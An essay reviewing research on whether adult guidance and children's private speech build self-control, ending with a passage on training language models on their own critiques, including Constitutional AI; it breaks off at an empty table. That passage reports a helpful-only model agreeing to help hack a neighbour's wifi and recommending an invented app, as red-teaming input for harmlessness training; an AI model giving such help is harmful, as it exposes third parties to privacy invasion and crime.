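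The *smalltalk* researchers studied disadvantaged families in Victoria, Australia, whose children were between one and three. They randomly assigned each location to offer an ordinary playgroup, a *smalltalk* playgroup, or a *smalltalk* playgroup with coaching at home. The coach filmed the parent trying a technique and then watched the film with them. About five years later, teachers as well as parents rated the children's effortful control.

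Five months after the programme, coached parents were better at what the researchers called maintaining and extending the child's focus. For example, a mother might notice her son pushing a toy lorry and suggest a load for it, so that he plays with it for longer. This resembles keeping the child on course, one of the jobs Wood, Bruner and Ross gave their tutor. Children whose parents did more of this had better effortful control at seven and a half, and Bennett and colleagues concluded that coaching had improved the children's self-control by making parents better at supporting their focus.

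They also tested whether the benefit came through home learning activities, parents' responses to what the child said, or parents' use of descriptive language, and found no support for any of these. That is slightly awkward for a theory in which children take over adults' words, because the last two routes, which most involved talk, made no detectable difference. But descriptive language means remarks such as "that's a big red lorry", which give a child vocabulary more than instructions. The trial didn't test whether phrases like "what do we need next?" would have worked better.

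An indirect effect is also weaker evidence than a simple difference between randomized groups. Researchers chose at random which parents had coaching, but not which of them learned to extend their child's focus. Perhaps the parents of attentive toddlers found this easier, and the same toddlers became attentive schoolchildren. Only 669 of the 1,201 families took part in the follow-up, and those who dropped out tended to be poorer. The benefit may have been different for the families the programme was most meant to reach.

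Family Check-Up comes closest to testing whether scaffolding is the mediator, the step through which a programme has its effect. Among families in the programme, children whose parents had become better by age three at structuring situations to suit them had more effortful control at five. A later follow-up also found better inhibitory control at eight and a half to ten and a half among children whose families had taken part. The first result has the same weakness as the *smalltalk* result, since nobody assigned parents to improve their scaffolding. The programme also offered families tailored help with many kinds of problems, so even a clear benefit couldn't be attributed to scaffolding alone.

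In the Partners in Play trial, which had a more precise target, parents learned when to step in and when to hold back as their preschoolers met a challenge during play. A similar question had troubled Wood when he was programming computer tutors. The parents gave more autonomy support afterwards, and their children's self-regulation improved moderately. But the researchers had hoped for 50 parent-child pairs and, during the pandemic, ended up with 10 in the trained group and 11 in the comparison group, so only a very large effect would have been likely to reach statistical significance.

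The trial also lost some of the protection that randomization gives, because 11 of the 32 pairs who started did not finish and the analysis left out three families that missed too many workshops through illness. Leaving out families can make a programme look better than it is if they missed workshops for reasons connected with the child's behaviour. The trial does show that parents can learn to hold back in eight weeks, which any larger test would depend on.

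### Age, outcome and dose

Guidance may have to come early to help. In Valcan's meta-analysis, cognitive parenting had a stronger link with executive function in younger children, while the links with warmth and negative parenting were about the same at all ages. Neale and Whitebread found a link only for contingency at 12 months, and Khurana and colleagues found that parenting predicted change in executive function only up to middle childhood. These results could help explain why one session of contingent tutoring made no difference to the three-year-olds in the Dutch replication, although that experiment measured puzzle-building, not self-control.

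In the trials, an earlier start didn't go with a larger gain. Parents as Teachers began soon after birth but showed little benefit at age three. Play and Learning Strategies began at age three or later and reported a gain. An early start may help, but it doesn't make up for a programme that teaches the wrong thing or for measures that don't detect the benefit.

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. The correlation of .20 and the trial average of 0.07 are both for executive function, which researchers mostly test with tasks such as sorting cards by a new rule. The more encouraging trials looked at effortful control, and at least two of them relied partly or wholly on ratings by adults. A child who has become easier to live with may get a better rating without getting any faster at sorting cards. The better rating could reflect a real benefit that the tasks miss,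 or a change in the parents' opinion of the child. Ratings by teachers who don't know which families had training are the best way to distinguish these explanations.

Even within one trial, the result can depend on the choice of measure. The Parents as Teachers researchers used two measures of effortful control and found a gain on one, but only when they limited the analysis to children with complete data. When they estimated the missing scores statistically, they found no gain on either measure.

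More training isn't reliably better. Parents as Teachers offered at least 20 home visits, while *smalltalk* with coaching offered only six, plus the playgroup. Day and colleagues, the Partners in Play team, report that their earlier review of preschool programmes found no clear effect of length or number of sessions on self-regulation. Programmes more often worked if participants practised a skill and got feedback on it. The *smalltalk* results fit this pattern. The playgroups taught the same techniques with and without coaching, but only the coached parents improved at extending a child's focus. However, the coached parents also had more sessions, so we can't tell from the trial whether the feedback or the extra time helped.

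Better guidance probably improves children's self-control a little, particularly in the first few years and when parents actually change how they help. The evidence for a large effect is poor. It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from contingent help itself, because parents who adjust their help well are often warmer and calmer too.

### Whether private speech carries the effect

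If Vygotsky was right, guidance should improve self-control partly by giving children something useful to say to themselves. Researchers have some evidence that this self-talk improves self-control. For her thesis, *Developmental Changes in Electrophysiology and Speech during Problem-Solving* (2019), Whedon recorded 180 three-year-olds as they worked on a hard puzzle while their mothers sat nearby but couldn't help. A year later, the children did tasks that measured inhibitory control, and their mothers and the experimenters rated the children's inhibitory control.

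Children who talked more during the puzzle had worse inhibitory control at four. Whedon suggests that some of the most talkative children were more upset by the puzzle. But children had better control if a larger share of what they said to themselves was mature private speech, meaning remarks that were about the task and matched what their hands were doing. Saying "this one goes here" while placing a piece would count as mature, and groaning "I can't, I can't" would not. Children who used more of their social speech to ask for help also had better control a year later.

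Whedon, Perry and colleagues (2021), in *Private speech and the development of self-regulation*, followed 160 children for longer, measuring private speech during the puzzle at age three, inhibitory control at four and emotion regulation at nine. More mature private speech again predicted better inhibitory control, and the link was stronger in children whose mothers described them as quick to anger. For children with average or above-average anger, more mature speech at three was also indirectly associated with better emotion regulation at nine, through inhibitory control at four.

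Whedon and colleagues think that placid children tend to have good inhibitory control and may not need to talk themselves through a frustrating puzzle. This explanation is sensible, and it would mean that private speech matters most for the children who find self-control hardest. But the estimate of how much the indirect effect depended on anger was very imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 3.60. Three-year-olds with good self-control are also more likely to keep working on the puzzle, and therefore to keep talking about it, so their speech could be a sign of self-control they already had.

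The last step, from inhibitory control to managing emotions, is also uncertain. *Examining early inhibitory control and emotion regulation as predictors of childhood internalizing and externalizing problems* reports no link between inhibitory control in toddlers and emotion regulation at six. The researchers measured inhibitory control at a younger age than Whedon did, and two years can matter a great deal at that age. Still, each step in a sequence that spans six years needs support from more than one sample.

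Whedon and colleagues started with what the children said at three and did not test whether parents' earlier help had led to it. Day and Smith's study of mothers and toddlers covered only the link between parents' help and children's speech. Together, the two studies don't show that better guidance improves self-control, because the same children might not show both links.

Day's dissertation on emotion coaching comes closest to having all three parts, but it doesn't support private speech as the middle step. Parents who encouraged their children to talk about negative feelings had children with more effortful control, and these children were less prone to anger and sadness. Effortful control accounted statistically for the link between coaching and emotion. Coaching didn't predict the children's unhelpful private speech, so that kind of speech couldn't have explained the link.

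But Day measured speech that gets in the way, not speech that helps. Parents rated both effortful control and negative emotion on the same questionnaire, which can make the two look more closely related than they are. None of the studies described here measured guidance, then private speech, then self-control in the same children.

Part of the effect may be due to language skills more generally. Bennett and colleagues note that in the Family Check-Up trial, children's vocabulary partly explained the link between parenting and effortful control. A larger vocabulary gives a child more words for talking to himself, but it also helps him understand instructions such as "wait until I ring the bell", which would improve his score without any private speech.

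Even if guidance does improve self-control through private speech, speech probably accounts for only part of the benefit. Suppose that good guidance correlates at .30 with mature private speech, about as high as the strongest result in Brisbane, and that mature private speech correlates at .30 with later self-control. If guidance worked only through speech, its correlation with self-control would be .30 × .30 = .09, less than half of the .20 in the meta-analysis. Both links would have to be about .45 to produce .20. Links that strong could look weaker if private speech was measured unreliably. Otherwise, most of the correlation must come from other sources, such as practice at sticking with a hard task, the genes that parents and children share, or the child's own effect on the parent.

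## Whether adult guidance is necessary

Nearly every child in the studies of parents and teachers had some adult guidance, so a correlation in those studies, strong or weak, can't show whether children need it.

Suppose a child needs ten guided activities a week to start talking himself through tasks, and every family in a study provides between 50 and 500. All the children would talk themselves through tasks, and the amount of guidance would not correlate with how well they did it, even though none of them could have learned to without guidance.

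### Four things "prerequisite" could mean

Someone who calls adult guidance a prerequisite for self-regulatory speech could mean any of four claims.

| Claim | What it means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Without guidance, self-regulatory speech does not appear | One unguided child who clearly directs himself in words |
| Quality | Without guidance, it appears but never becomes good | Unguided children whose speech becomes as useful, and eventually as silent, as other children's |
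| Speed | Without guidance, it develops more slowly | Unguided children who keep pace with guided ones |
| Task | Guidance is necessary only for certain tasks | Children who learn to direct themselves on those tasks alone |

Whether adult guidance is necessary depends largely on what counts as guidance, which here still means help with a task. If it included everything adults say near a child, the claim that guidance is always necessary would mean only that children must be exposed to a language before they can talk to themselves in it, which nobody disputes.

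The task claim is about tasks like filling the cargo spaces in Wertsch's truck puzzle, where a child who doesn't know the goal can't notice an error.

No known group of children differs from other children only in lacking adult guidance. Researchers therefore have to rely on cases in which one factor in Vygotsky's account is missing or altered, and each case has its own complications.

### Teaching impulsive children what to say

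If private speech comes from adults' words, perhaps adults can directly teach children what to say to themselves. The psychologists Donald Meichenbaum and Joseph Goodman tried this in *Training Impulsive Children to Talk to Themselves* (1971), and their method became known as self-instructional training.

Harris (1982), in *Cognitive-Behavior Modification*, describes four steps. First, an adult does a task while talking aloud, and the child watches. The child then does the task while saying the same words, at first with the adult's help and then without it. Next the child whispers the words, often in shortened form, and finally only thinks them.

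In one test for impulsive children, the child must find the exact copy of a drawing among several near-copies. A child trained for this might begin with "What do I have to do?" and go on to "Look at one at a time" and "Did I check them all?" The adult also models staying calm after a mistake and praising oneself for a success. Meichenbaum wanted the adult to fit the training to each child, discourage mimicry, and sometimes make mistakes for the child to catch. Harris complains that many later researchers ignored these guidelines.

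In the first of Meichenbaum and Goodman's two experiments, 15 children aged seven to nine were divided among three groups. Five learned to instruct themselves over four sessions of increasingly hard tasks. They improved more than the others on tests of impulsivity, but their classroom behaviour did not clearly change. The second experiment compared watching an adult model with watching and also practising the self-instructions. According to a digest on the education website Hoagies' Gifted, the children who only watched slowed down, but those who also practised made fewer errors.

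Larger programmes also had difficulty producing gains beyond the tests. Harris describes one by Douglas and colleagues (1976), in which 18 hyperactive boys had 24 one-hour sessions over three months, and their parents and teachers learned the techniques too. The boys became more persistent, less impulsive on tests and better at reading aloud, and they still showed these gains three months later. But there was little sign of improvement in arithmetic or in teachers' ratings of hyperactive behaviour, the problem that had brought most of them to the programme.

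By 1995, Diaz and Berk, two leading researchers on private speech, had given up on self-instructional training in its usual form. In *A Vygotskian critique of self-instructional training* (1995), they write that it "has repeatedly failed to promote self-control or improve academic performance" in impulsive, hyperactive and learning-disabled children. That is a little harsh, since a 1989 review by Dush, Hirt and Schroeder, which Diaz and Berk cite, found that children who had learned to change what they said to themselves did about half a standard deviation better than untreated children. But that average covers many kinds of behaviour problem, and children can improve on a test that resembles their training without behaving differently in class.

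### What the training assumed

Diaz and Berk trace the failure of self-instructional training to four assumptions. One is that children with learning and behaviour problems lack private speech or use it badly. Ruvolo's *The Effect of the Self-Instructional Training Component of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* recommends the training because private speech "does not develop spontaneously in impulsive children". The evidence is mostly against this. *Private Speech and Self-Regulation in Children with Impulse-Control Difficulties* reports that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) go through much the same stages of private speech as other children. *The Role of Inner Speech in Executive Functioning Tasks* cites later research in which children with ADHD went through the stages more slowly and said more that was unrelated to the task. Training may not add much for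 children who already tell themselves what to do.

The assumption fits some other children better. Harris found that young learning-disabled children said very little to themselves that was relevant to the problem they were working on. After training, they made more relevant remarks and fewer irrelevant ones, persisted longer and did better.

Diaz and Berk also question whether hearing an adult's self-instructions makes children talk to themselves more of their own accord. Harris's result suggests that it sometimes does, and a larger study supports this. *Improving social emotional functioning in adolescents with Developmental Language Disorders* describes a programme for 187 children aged four to seven who had trouble learning language. Compared with a control group, the trained children improved in self-directed speech, planning and problem solving. The researchers did not measure whether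 the children managed better in daily life, but the result is evidence that adults can improve children's self-talk, at least when the children have trouble with language.

The third assumption is that children's actions match their speech, so a child who says "slow down" will slow down. Harris summarizes experiments by Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria, who thought that children of three or four can use their own speech to start an action but not yet to stop one. An excited older child may have the same problem and shout "slowly, slowly" while grabbing the nearest piece.

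A more promising approach is to tie the words to a particular moment. *Psychological Treatments for Hyperactivity and Impulsivity in Children with ADHD* describes research in which children with ADHD made if-then plans, such as "if I see this picture, then I will not press the button". The plans helped them hold back a response about as much as the stimulant methylphenidate did. This suggests that the timing of a child's words may matter as much as whether he says them, although holding back a button press is very different from sitting through a lesson.

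The last assumption is that internalizing speech only means saying it more quietly. The training moves from speaking to whispering to silence, as private speech does, but the script is still the adult's even when the child recites it silently. Vygotsky thought that speech also changes in structure and purpose as it is internalized. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough mention the related criticism that "Think Aloud" programmes prescribe strategies to children instead of helping them develop their own.

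*Self-instruction interventions with non-self-controlled children* tested something close to this criticism with 48 third- and fourth-grade pupils. One group rehearsed instructions written for the maths problems they were practising, a second rehearsed general problem-solving instructions, a third worked out useful instructions for themselves with an adult's prompting, and a fourth had ordinary teaching. The pupils who rehearsed the maths instructions improved at the maths problems but not significantly on other tasks. Gains carried over to other tasks most among the pupils who had worked out their own instructions.

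A teacher in the IRIS Center's *What techniques will help Alexandra and Zach become independent learners* describes a boy who seems to have used self-regulatory speech spontaneously. Frustrated by a puzzle, he pushed back from the table and said in a singsong voice, "I am not going to get mad. Mad makes me do bad." He then went back to work and put in more pieces than any other child in his group. The rhyme sounds like his own, though this is only an anecdote.

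The poor record of self-instructional training shows that an adult's words are not sufficient, but it doesn't show whether adult guidance is necessary. The training's successes are also hard to interpret. Anastopoulos points out in *Therapeutic Component Considerations* that researchers had overlooked the step in which the adult guides the child through the task. When a trained child improves, the cause may be this help rather than the self-talk.

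### Prompts that work at once, and roles that pass to the pupil

Children can also benefit from speech that nobody has trained. Winsler reviews experiments in which researchers asked children to name the relevant feature of a task, for example by saying "blue" before sorting a card by colour. This generally improved their performance, especially at age three, when children often don't think to do it themselves.

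A three-year-old who improves immediately after such a request already had the words and the ability to use them, but didn't think to use them then. Flavell and his colleagues called this a production deficiency. Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell (1967) taught six- and seven-year-olds who didn't rehearse the names of pictures to do so, and their memory improved to the level of children who rehearsed without being asked. When the researchers let them choose whether to rehearse, more than half of the trained children stopped rehearsing. An adult's prompt can therefore produce useful speech within minutes, but the child may keep depending on the adult to start it.

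Reciprocal teaching gives pupils the job of starting and leading the discussion of a text. Palincsar and Brown (1984) developed it for pupils of about 12 who could read the words of a text but understood little of it. A teacher and a small group read a passage together. The teacher summarizes it, asks a question about it, clears up anything confusing, and predicts what comes next. A pupil then does the same for the next passage. At first the pupil may manage only a vague question, which the teacher helps to improve. The teacher gradually does less over about 20 sessions.

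This is close to what the American Federation of Teachers' *Cognitive Apprenticeship* describes in traditional crafts, where the expert "turns over more and more responsibility" to the apprentice. Pupils in reciprocal teaching take over the adult's role and have to work out what to say about each new text, whereas pupils in self-instructional training take over the adult's words. For example, a girl who asked her classmates a good question about whales has to think of a new one when the text is about volcanoes.

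Rosenshine and Meister (1994) reviewed 16 studies of reciprocal teaching. The median gain was 0.88 standard deviations on the researchers' own tests and 0.32 on standardized tests. The smaller figure is the better guide, because the researchers' tests tended to resemble the lessons. It is still a useful gain for a few weeks' work, and it is evidence for the task claim, since poor readers often can't tell that they have misunderstood a text. But the pupils were older and the outcome was reading comprehension, so we can't infer that the method would help an impulsive six-year-old wait his turn.

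### Communities in which adults teach differently

Comparisons between cultures come closer to removing guidance, but still leave much of it in place. Berk and Garvin (1984) observed 36 children aged five to ten from low-income families at a school in the mountains of Kentucky. The children talked to themselves, and much of what they said described or directed their own actions. They seemed to shift to muttering and silence later than the middle-class children Kohlberg and his colleagues had studied. Berk and Garvin suggested that Appalachian parents communicated less in words and more by gesture, giving their children less verbal guidance to draw on.

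If this explanation is right, the study supports the speed claim and counts against any version of the absolute claim that requires a lot of verbal instruction. However, the two groups of children also differed in income and schooling, and the researchers observed them in different settings. Some of the Appalachian children's apparent delay may also have been ordinary development measured against too early a timetable. In a study of 2,156 American children and teenagers that Winsler describes, whispering and muttering during a planning task did not peak until age nine, when 28 per cent of children did it, compared with 13 per cent at five. Vygotsky had expected the change to happen sooner.

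Schooling may matter more than either age or parents. Winsler also describes Spanish research on middle-aged adults at an education centre, some of whom couldn't read. Those with more education and better literacy talked to themselves less, and their speech was more internalized. They had all been adults for decades, so growing up can't explain the difference. But the researchers didn't control how much schooling people received, and people who already plan well silently may find it easier to stay in school.

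Al-Namlah, Fernyhough and Meins (2006) compared 63 Saudi and 58 British children aged four to eight. They expected differences because they assumed that adults in the two countries talk with boys and girls in different ways. Children in both countries used self-regulatory private speech, the Saudi children slightly more. Across the whole sample, children who used more of it were also more likely to remember pictures by their names. This suggests that putting things into words is a general development that doesn't depend on one national style of upbringing. But the researchers did not measure how adults guided the children, and children in both countries had some guidance, so the study doesn't test whether guidance is necessary.

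Self-control can also develop well under guidance that would score poorly on the measures used in many of the Western studies. In *Waiting for the Second Treat*, Lamm and colleagues (2018) tested 125 four-year-olds from middle-class German families and 76 from Nso farming families in rural Cameroon. The experimenter gave each child a treat and promised a second if the child didn't eat the first while the experimenter was away. About 70 per cent of the Nso children waited the full ten minutes, compared with fewer than 30 per cent of the German children. The Nso children also moved about less while they waited, and some fell asleep.

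Nso mothers tended to take the lead with their babies and expect obedience and calm, while German mothers put more weight on the child's own wishes. The Nso children therefore had plenty of guidance, though a researcher looking for autonomy support would probably score it low. Their case makes it hard to argue that children need to direct their own play to learn self-control.

The waiting test may also favour children who take an adult's word seriously. Sitting still because an adult expects it looks more like obeying a command than making one's own plan. The study did not measure what the children said to themselves.

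In many communities children learn largely by watching. Correa-Chávez and Rogoff (2009) had an adult show one child how to make a toy while a sibling waited nearby with something else to do. Guatemalan Mayan children from families with little experience of Western schooling watched the lesson more than European American children did. They also needed less help when their own turn came about a week later.

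An adult teacher was present, but she adjusted her help to the sibling, adding hints after the sibling's mistakes regardless of what the watching child understood. By the contingent shift rule, the watching child received no guidance, yet still learned. Children who grow up doing a lot of their learning by watching may need an adult whose activities they can see more than one who adjusts to their failures.

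Adults may not need to talk to small children very much. Cristia and colleagues (2019) estimated that among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in lowland Bolivia, adults and older children spoke directly to children under four for less than a minute per daylight hour on average. Tsimane children still learn to talk. Recording them alone with a hard task would be one of the best available tests of how little instruction is enough.

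### Deaf children who meet sign language late

Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language when the child is born. Some of these children have little access to any language for years. If adults' guidance has to reach a child through language, these children should have trouble with both self-directed speech and self-control.

Many deaf and hard-of-hearing people have trouble with self-control. In *Beyond the Senses*, Camminga, Hermans and colleagues (2021) connect their difficulties with executive function to their self-directed speech. They think that talking to themselves lets people think about things they can't currently see or hear, and that this depends on how well developed their word meanings are. For example, a child who knows "same" only as a label for two red bricks can't use the word to check a pattern.

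Deafness itself doesn't seem to cause problems with executive function. Hall and colleagues (2017) found that parents reported no more of these problems in deaf children who had learned sign language from birth than in hearing children. Botting and colleagues (2017) gave 108 deaf and 125 hearing children executive function tasks that needed no speech, and the deaf children did worse on average. Differences in vocabulary statistically explained this gap, but differences in executive function did not explain the gap in vocabulary. This suggests that language helps build executive function.

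But a hearing mother who can't sign fluently has trouble teaching her deaf child to use words, and also explaining a puzzle, correcting a mistake or telling him that dinner will be late. He misses ordinary conversation as well as her guidance, along with what hearing children pick up by overhearing. Children who are slow to learn language for other reasons present a similar problem. They often have less mature self-talk, but *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* notes that researchers haven't established which causes which.

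Goldin-Meadow describes a more useful case in *The Resilience of Language* (2003). A deaf American boy, whose hearing parents had not exposed him to a sign language, had invented a system of gestures. While copying a model made of blocks, he traced in the air the shape of the block he needed next. When the experimenter offered him a block of that shape, he ignored it, so the gesture was apparently for himself.

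A gesture isn't private speech in the usual sense, but it seems to have served the same purpose. He could hardly have been repeating what an adult had told him, because the adults around him didn't use his system. This is strong evidence against the idea that self-directed speech has to be made from other people's instructions. It doesn't show that he could have done it without guidance, since his parents played with him, pointed things out and showed him how to do things.

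### Children raised in institutions

Children in poorly staffed orphanages come closest to having no adult guidance. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned 136 of them in Romania either to move to foster families or to stay in ordinary institutional care. It is therefore the nearest thing to an experiment in giving guidance to children who have had almost none.

Early placement in foster care greatly improved children's language. Windsor and colleagues (2011) found that children who left institutions by about 15 months of age later had language close to that of other Romanian children their age, while those who left after their second birthday remained as far behind as the children who had stayed. Bos and colleagues (2009) tested executive function when the children were about eight and found that those who had lived in institutions did worse than children raised in their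 own families, with no clear advantage for those who had been fostered.

If guidance improved self-control mainly by giving children more language, we might expect the fostered children to have improved in both language and self-control. But many of them moved too late to get the full language benefit, and the overall average could hide a gain among those who moved early. Neither study recorded what the children said to themselves.

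The institutions cannot show the effect of guidance alone, because the children also lacked steady affection, someone to comfort them, conversation, toys and variety, and some had been in poor health since before they arrived. Any one of these problems could explain a child's poor self-control, and good foster care tries to make up for all of them at once.

### Help from other children

The helper in Vygotsky's zone of proximal development can be another child, and in much of the world older children do much of the childcare. Maynard (2002) filmed Mayan children aged three to eleven in Chiapas, Mexico, as they looked after their two-year-old siblings. The youngest caretakers mostly did things beside the toddler, but by about age eight, children were explaining, demonstrating and guiding the toddler's hands. A child can therefore get skilled help from someone who is still of primary-school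 age.

The helper seems to need to know more than the learner. Azmitia (1988) had five-year-olds copy a Lego model. Beginners paired with a more expert child improved and did better on their own afterwards, while beginners paired with another beginner did not gain in the same way. This fits the argument that a partner has to supply a standard the child can't yet apply.

*Speech and the Development of Mental Processes in the Child*, by Luria and Yudovich, describes an extreme case of five-year-old identical twins who spent nearly all their time together and spoke very little. When they did speak, they mostly used a private mixture of sounds and half-words that made sense only alongside what they were doing. They did not plan their games aloud or even keep to a theme for long. Luria and Yudovich put them in separate kindergarten groups, where nobody understood the private language. Within three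 months, both boys were talking much more normally and would announce what they were going to make before making it.

One twin also had speech lessons, but his brother made most of the same progress without them. Having to make themselves understood may have been enough. That would support Vygotsky's view that speech to oneself grows out of speech to others, but undermine the idea that somebody has to teach it. However, there were only two boys, and separating them gave them new adults, playmates and toys at the same time.

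### Talking in the dark

Toddlers also talk when nobody is there to help. The linguist Ruth Weir recorded her son Anthony, aged about two and a half, in his cot before he fell asleep, and published the results as *Language in the Crib* (1962). Without being prompted, he repeated sentences and changed one word at a time, as in a grammar exercise. For example, he asked about the colour of one thing after another.

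In *Narratives from the Crib* (1989), Katherine Nelson and her colleagues analysed the bedtime talk of a girl, Emily, from just before her second birthday until she was three. Emily often went over what her father had just told her about the next day, which looks like an adult's words becoming a child's own. She also tried to work out things he hadn't explained, and her speech was often more complex when she was alone than when she talked with him.

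Both children had attentive, talkative parents, so their monologues don't test the absolute claim. They suggest that a child, when alone, does things with language that no adult has modelled. But little of this was self-regulation in the usual sense. Anthony was lying in bed with no task to complete, and a child can enjoy playing with sentences for a year before using one to stop himself from taking a biscuit.

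### Self-control in animals and without words

Animals without speech can also restrain themselves. In *Dogs' insensitivity to scaffolding behaviour in an A-not-B task*, Neilands, Kingsley-Smith and Taylor (2021) taught 30 pet dogs to reach a treat through a gap at one end of a barrier. They then moved the gap to the other end, so the dogs had to suppress the habit of going to the first. Ten dogs got no help, ten saw the experimenter point to the new gap, and ten watched her walk through it.

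On the first attempt, nine of the ten dogs in each group went the wrong way. Over the next three attempts, the dogs without help made 2 errors in 30 attempts, compared with 1 for those that had seen the pointing and 4 for those that had seen the demonstration. The dogs learned to suppress the habit quickly, and help made no visible difference.

The evidence of no difference is modest, with ten dogs in each group. For pointing on the first attempt, the results were about three times as probable if it made no difference as if it did, which is roughly the threshold at which the researchers had decided to stop recruiting. Neilands and colleagues contrast this with children, who make fewer errors of this type when an adult points to the right place. They conclude that children have an inborn tendency to treat such signals as information. Such a small study of dogs can't establish what is inborn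 in children, but the contrast illustrates that guidance works only on a learner disposed to use it.

Chimpanzees can do something closer to what children do in the waiting test. Evans and Beran (2007) offered each of four chimpanzees sweets that kept accumulating until it took them. The chimpanzees waited longer when they had toys, and they played with the toys more when the sweets were within reach than when they weren't. They seem to have been distracting themselves, as some children do by singing or looking away.

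People don't always use words to plan. In the American planning study that Winsler describes, about 60 per cent of participants used some kind of speech, aloud or silent, and this share hardly changed between ages 5 and 17. The rest neither showed nor reported any. Some of them may have talked silently without noticing, but others probably planned with images or by trying moves. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough also mention autistic adults who solved the Tower of London task, apparently without verbal strategies.

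Speech still helps many people. According to *The Self Course*, adults had more trouble holding back responses to the wrong signal when they had to repeat a word that blocked their inner speech. But if self-control can develop without speech, a child's good self-control doesn't prove that guidance became private speech, and a child with poor self-control may still have good private speech.

### Which claims survive

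Nobody has shown that adult guidance is absolutely necessary, and the claim is probably false if guidance means help with tasks. The deaf boy's invented gestures, Anthony's drills and the untutored twin's new plans all suggest that children can turn communication to their own purposes without being taught how. These cases don't refute the claim, because all of these children had some help from adults. Children do seem to need somebody to communicate with. The deaf boy had that, but the twins had too little of it until they were separated.

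The quality claim is wrong if it means that children need skilled guidance or guidance closely fitted to them. Self-regulatory speech appeared in Kentucky, Saudi Arabia and Britain, where children were probably raised quite differently, and the Nso children had excellent self-control with guidance that left them little choice. It is unknown whether private speech could become good with no guidance at all. Children in institutions or without early language might provide evidence, but they lacked so much else that poor private speech among them would be only weak evidence that guidance is necessary.

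The claim that adult guidance speeds up development is more plausible. The Appalachian study suggests this, and the programme for children with language disorders shows that guided practice can help children improve sooner. I expect the effect to be modest for most children and larger for those with language difficulties.

The task claim has the best support. Reciprocal teaching helps pupils notice misunderstandings they would otherwise miss, and Azmitia's beginners gained from a partner who knew how to copy the model. Neither benefit requires an adult. A learner who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one needs an outside standard, which an older sister, a classmate or a lesson meant for someone else can supply.

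## Who guides a language model before it criticises itself

A child who checks a puzzle against the wrong standard won't find the mistake by checking more carefully. Developers train some language models on critiques that the models write of their own answers, and these models could have the same problem. A sceptic might put the worry as an argument by analogy:

1. Children's effective self-regulation comes from earlier regulation by someone more capable.
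2. That earlier stage gives children something they could not have produced alone.
3. A model trained on its own critiques has had no such stage.
4. Nothing else supplies what is missing.

The sceptic concludes that the model's self-critique lacks whatever children gain from guidance.

This section tests the third premise. The research on children supports the first premise only weakly, and it supports the second mainly for tasks whose goal the child doesn't yet know. If the third premise is false, the argument fails, although self-critique could still be poor for some other reason.

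### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe the objective. The model reads a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of the whole passage is the product of these steps:

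P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model so that real text becomes more probable. Suppose a page contains "try the corner first". After "try the", the model gives "corner" a probability of .1, and after "corner" it gives "first" a probability of .5, so the pair has a probability of .05. If training raises these to .2 and .6, the pair rises to .12. The probability rises because people wrote the phrase, whether or not it's good advice.

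Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and add human feedback. People compare two of the model's answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a preference model, which predicts what people would pick, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the preference model scores highly. They also penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, which stops it from producing gibberish that happens to score well. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model trained with human feedback outperformed a model more than 130 times larger that was trained without it.

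Self-critique can be used in two ways. If someone asks a chatbot to check its answer, the critique may improve that answer but doesn't change the model. Developers can also train the model on the results of its critiques, which affects all its later answers. The sceptic's argument is about this second use.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

The best-known method of this kind comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers.

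*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* started with a model that had already been trained with human feedback to be helpful. The model had no training in harmlessness, so it would help with almost anything. The researchers gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. When one prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model agreed and recommended an invented app called VeryEasyHack.

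The researchers then added a ready-made request to identify ways in which the answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers used a second ready-made request to have the model rewrite the answer without such content. In the new answer, the model advised strongly against the hacking and warned of legal trouble.

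The researchers wrote 16 principles, each consisting of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. They put each prompt through four rounds, drawing a principle at random each time. The model sometimes wrote a revision where it should have written a critique, so they also showed it worked examples of both.

Next they paired each original prompt with its revised answers and fine-tuned a pretrained model on these pairs, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. The pairs left out the critique, which was only a step towards the revised answer, so in the wifi case the new model learned to go straight from the question to the warning.

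In the last stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one that had only been pretrained, was given both answers and a principle, such as choosing the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If it assigned a probability of .8 to the answer with the warning and .2 to the answer with the app, those numbers became the label. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these harmlessness judgments and 135,296 human judgments about helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the preference model gave the assistant's answers.

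"Self-critique" is therefore a slightly imprecise name, because one model wrote the critiques, another learned from the revisions, and a third judged the pairs, though the three models were closely related.

### Whether the critiques mattered

Bai and colleagues also asked for revisions directly, without a critique. They scored both kinds of revision with a preference model trained on human judgments of harmlessness. In smaller models, revisions that followed a critique were generally less harmful. In larger models, the two kinds scored about the same, with only a slight advantage for those that followed a critique.

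In samples from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the researchers found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. This suggests that in large models the improvement came mostly from the human-written request. A model told to remove dangerous content may not need to write down what the danger is first.

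Bai and colleagues warn that their preference models become less reliable at high scores, so the scores may have been too crude to show a difference between revisions made with and without critiques. The result may therefore not parallel the way children go from talking aloud to thinking silently as they get older. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments partly because written criticism gives people some view of how the model arrives at a revision.

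### What people supplied

Bai and colleagues write in their abstract that a list of principles provided "the only human oversight". That is true of the harmlessness labels, but people contributed much more to the whole procedure.

| Step | People supplied | Models supplied |
|---|---|---|
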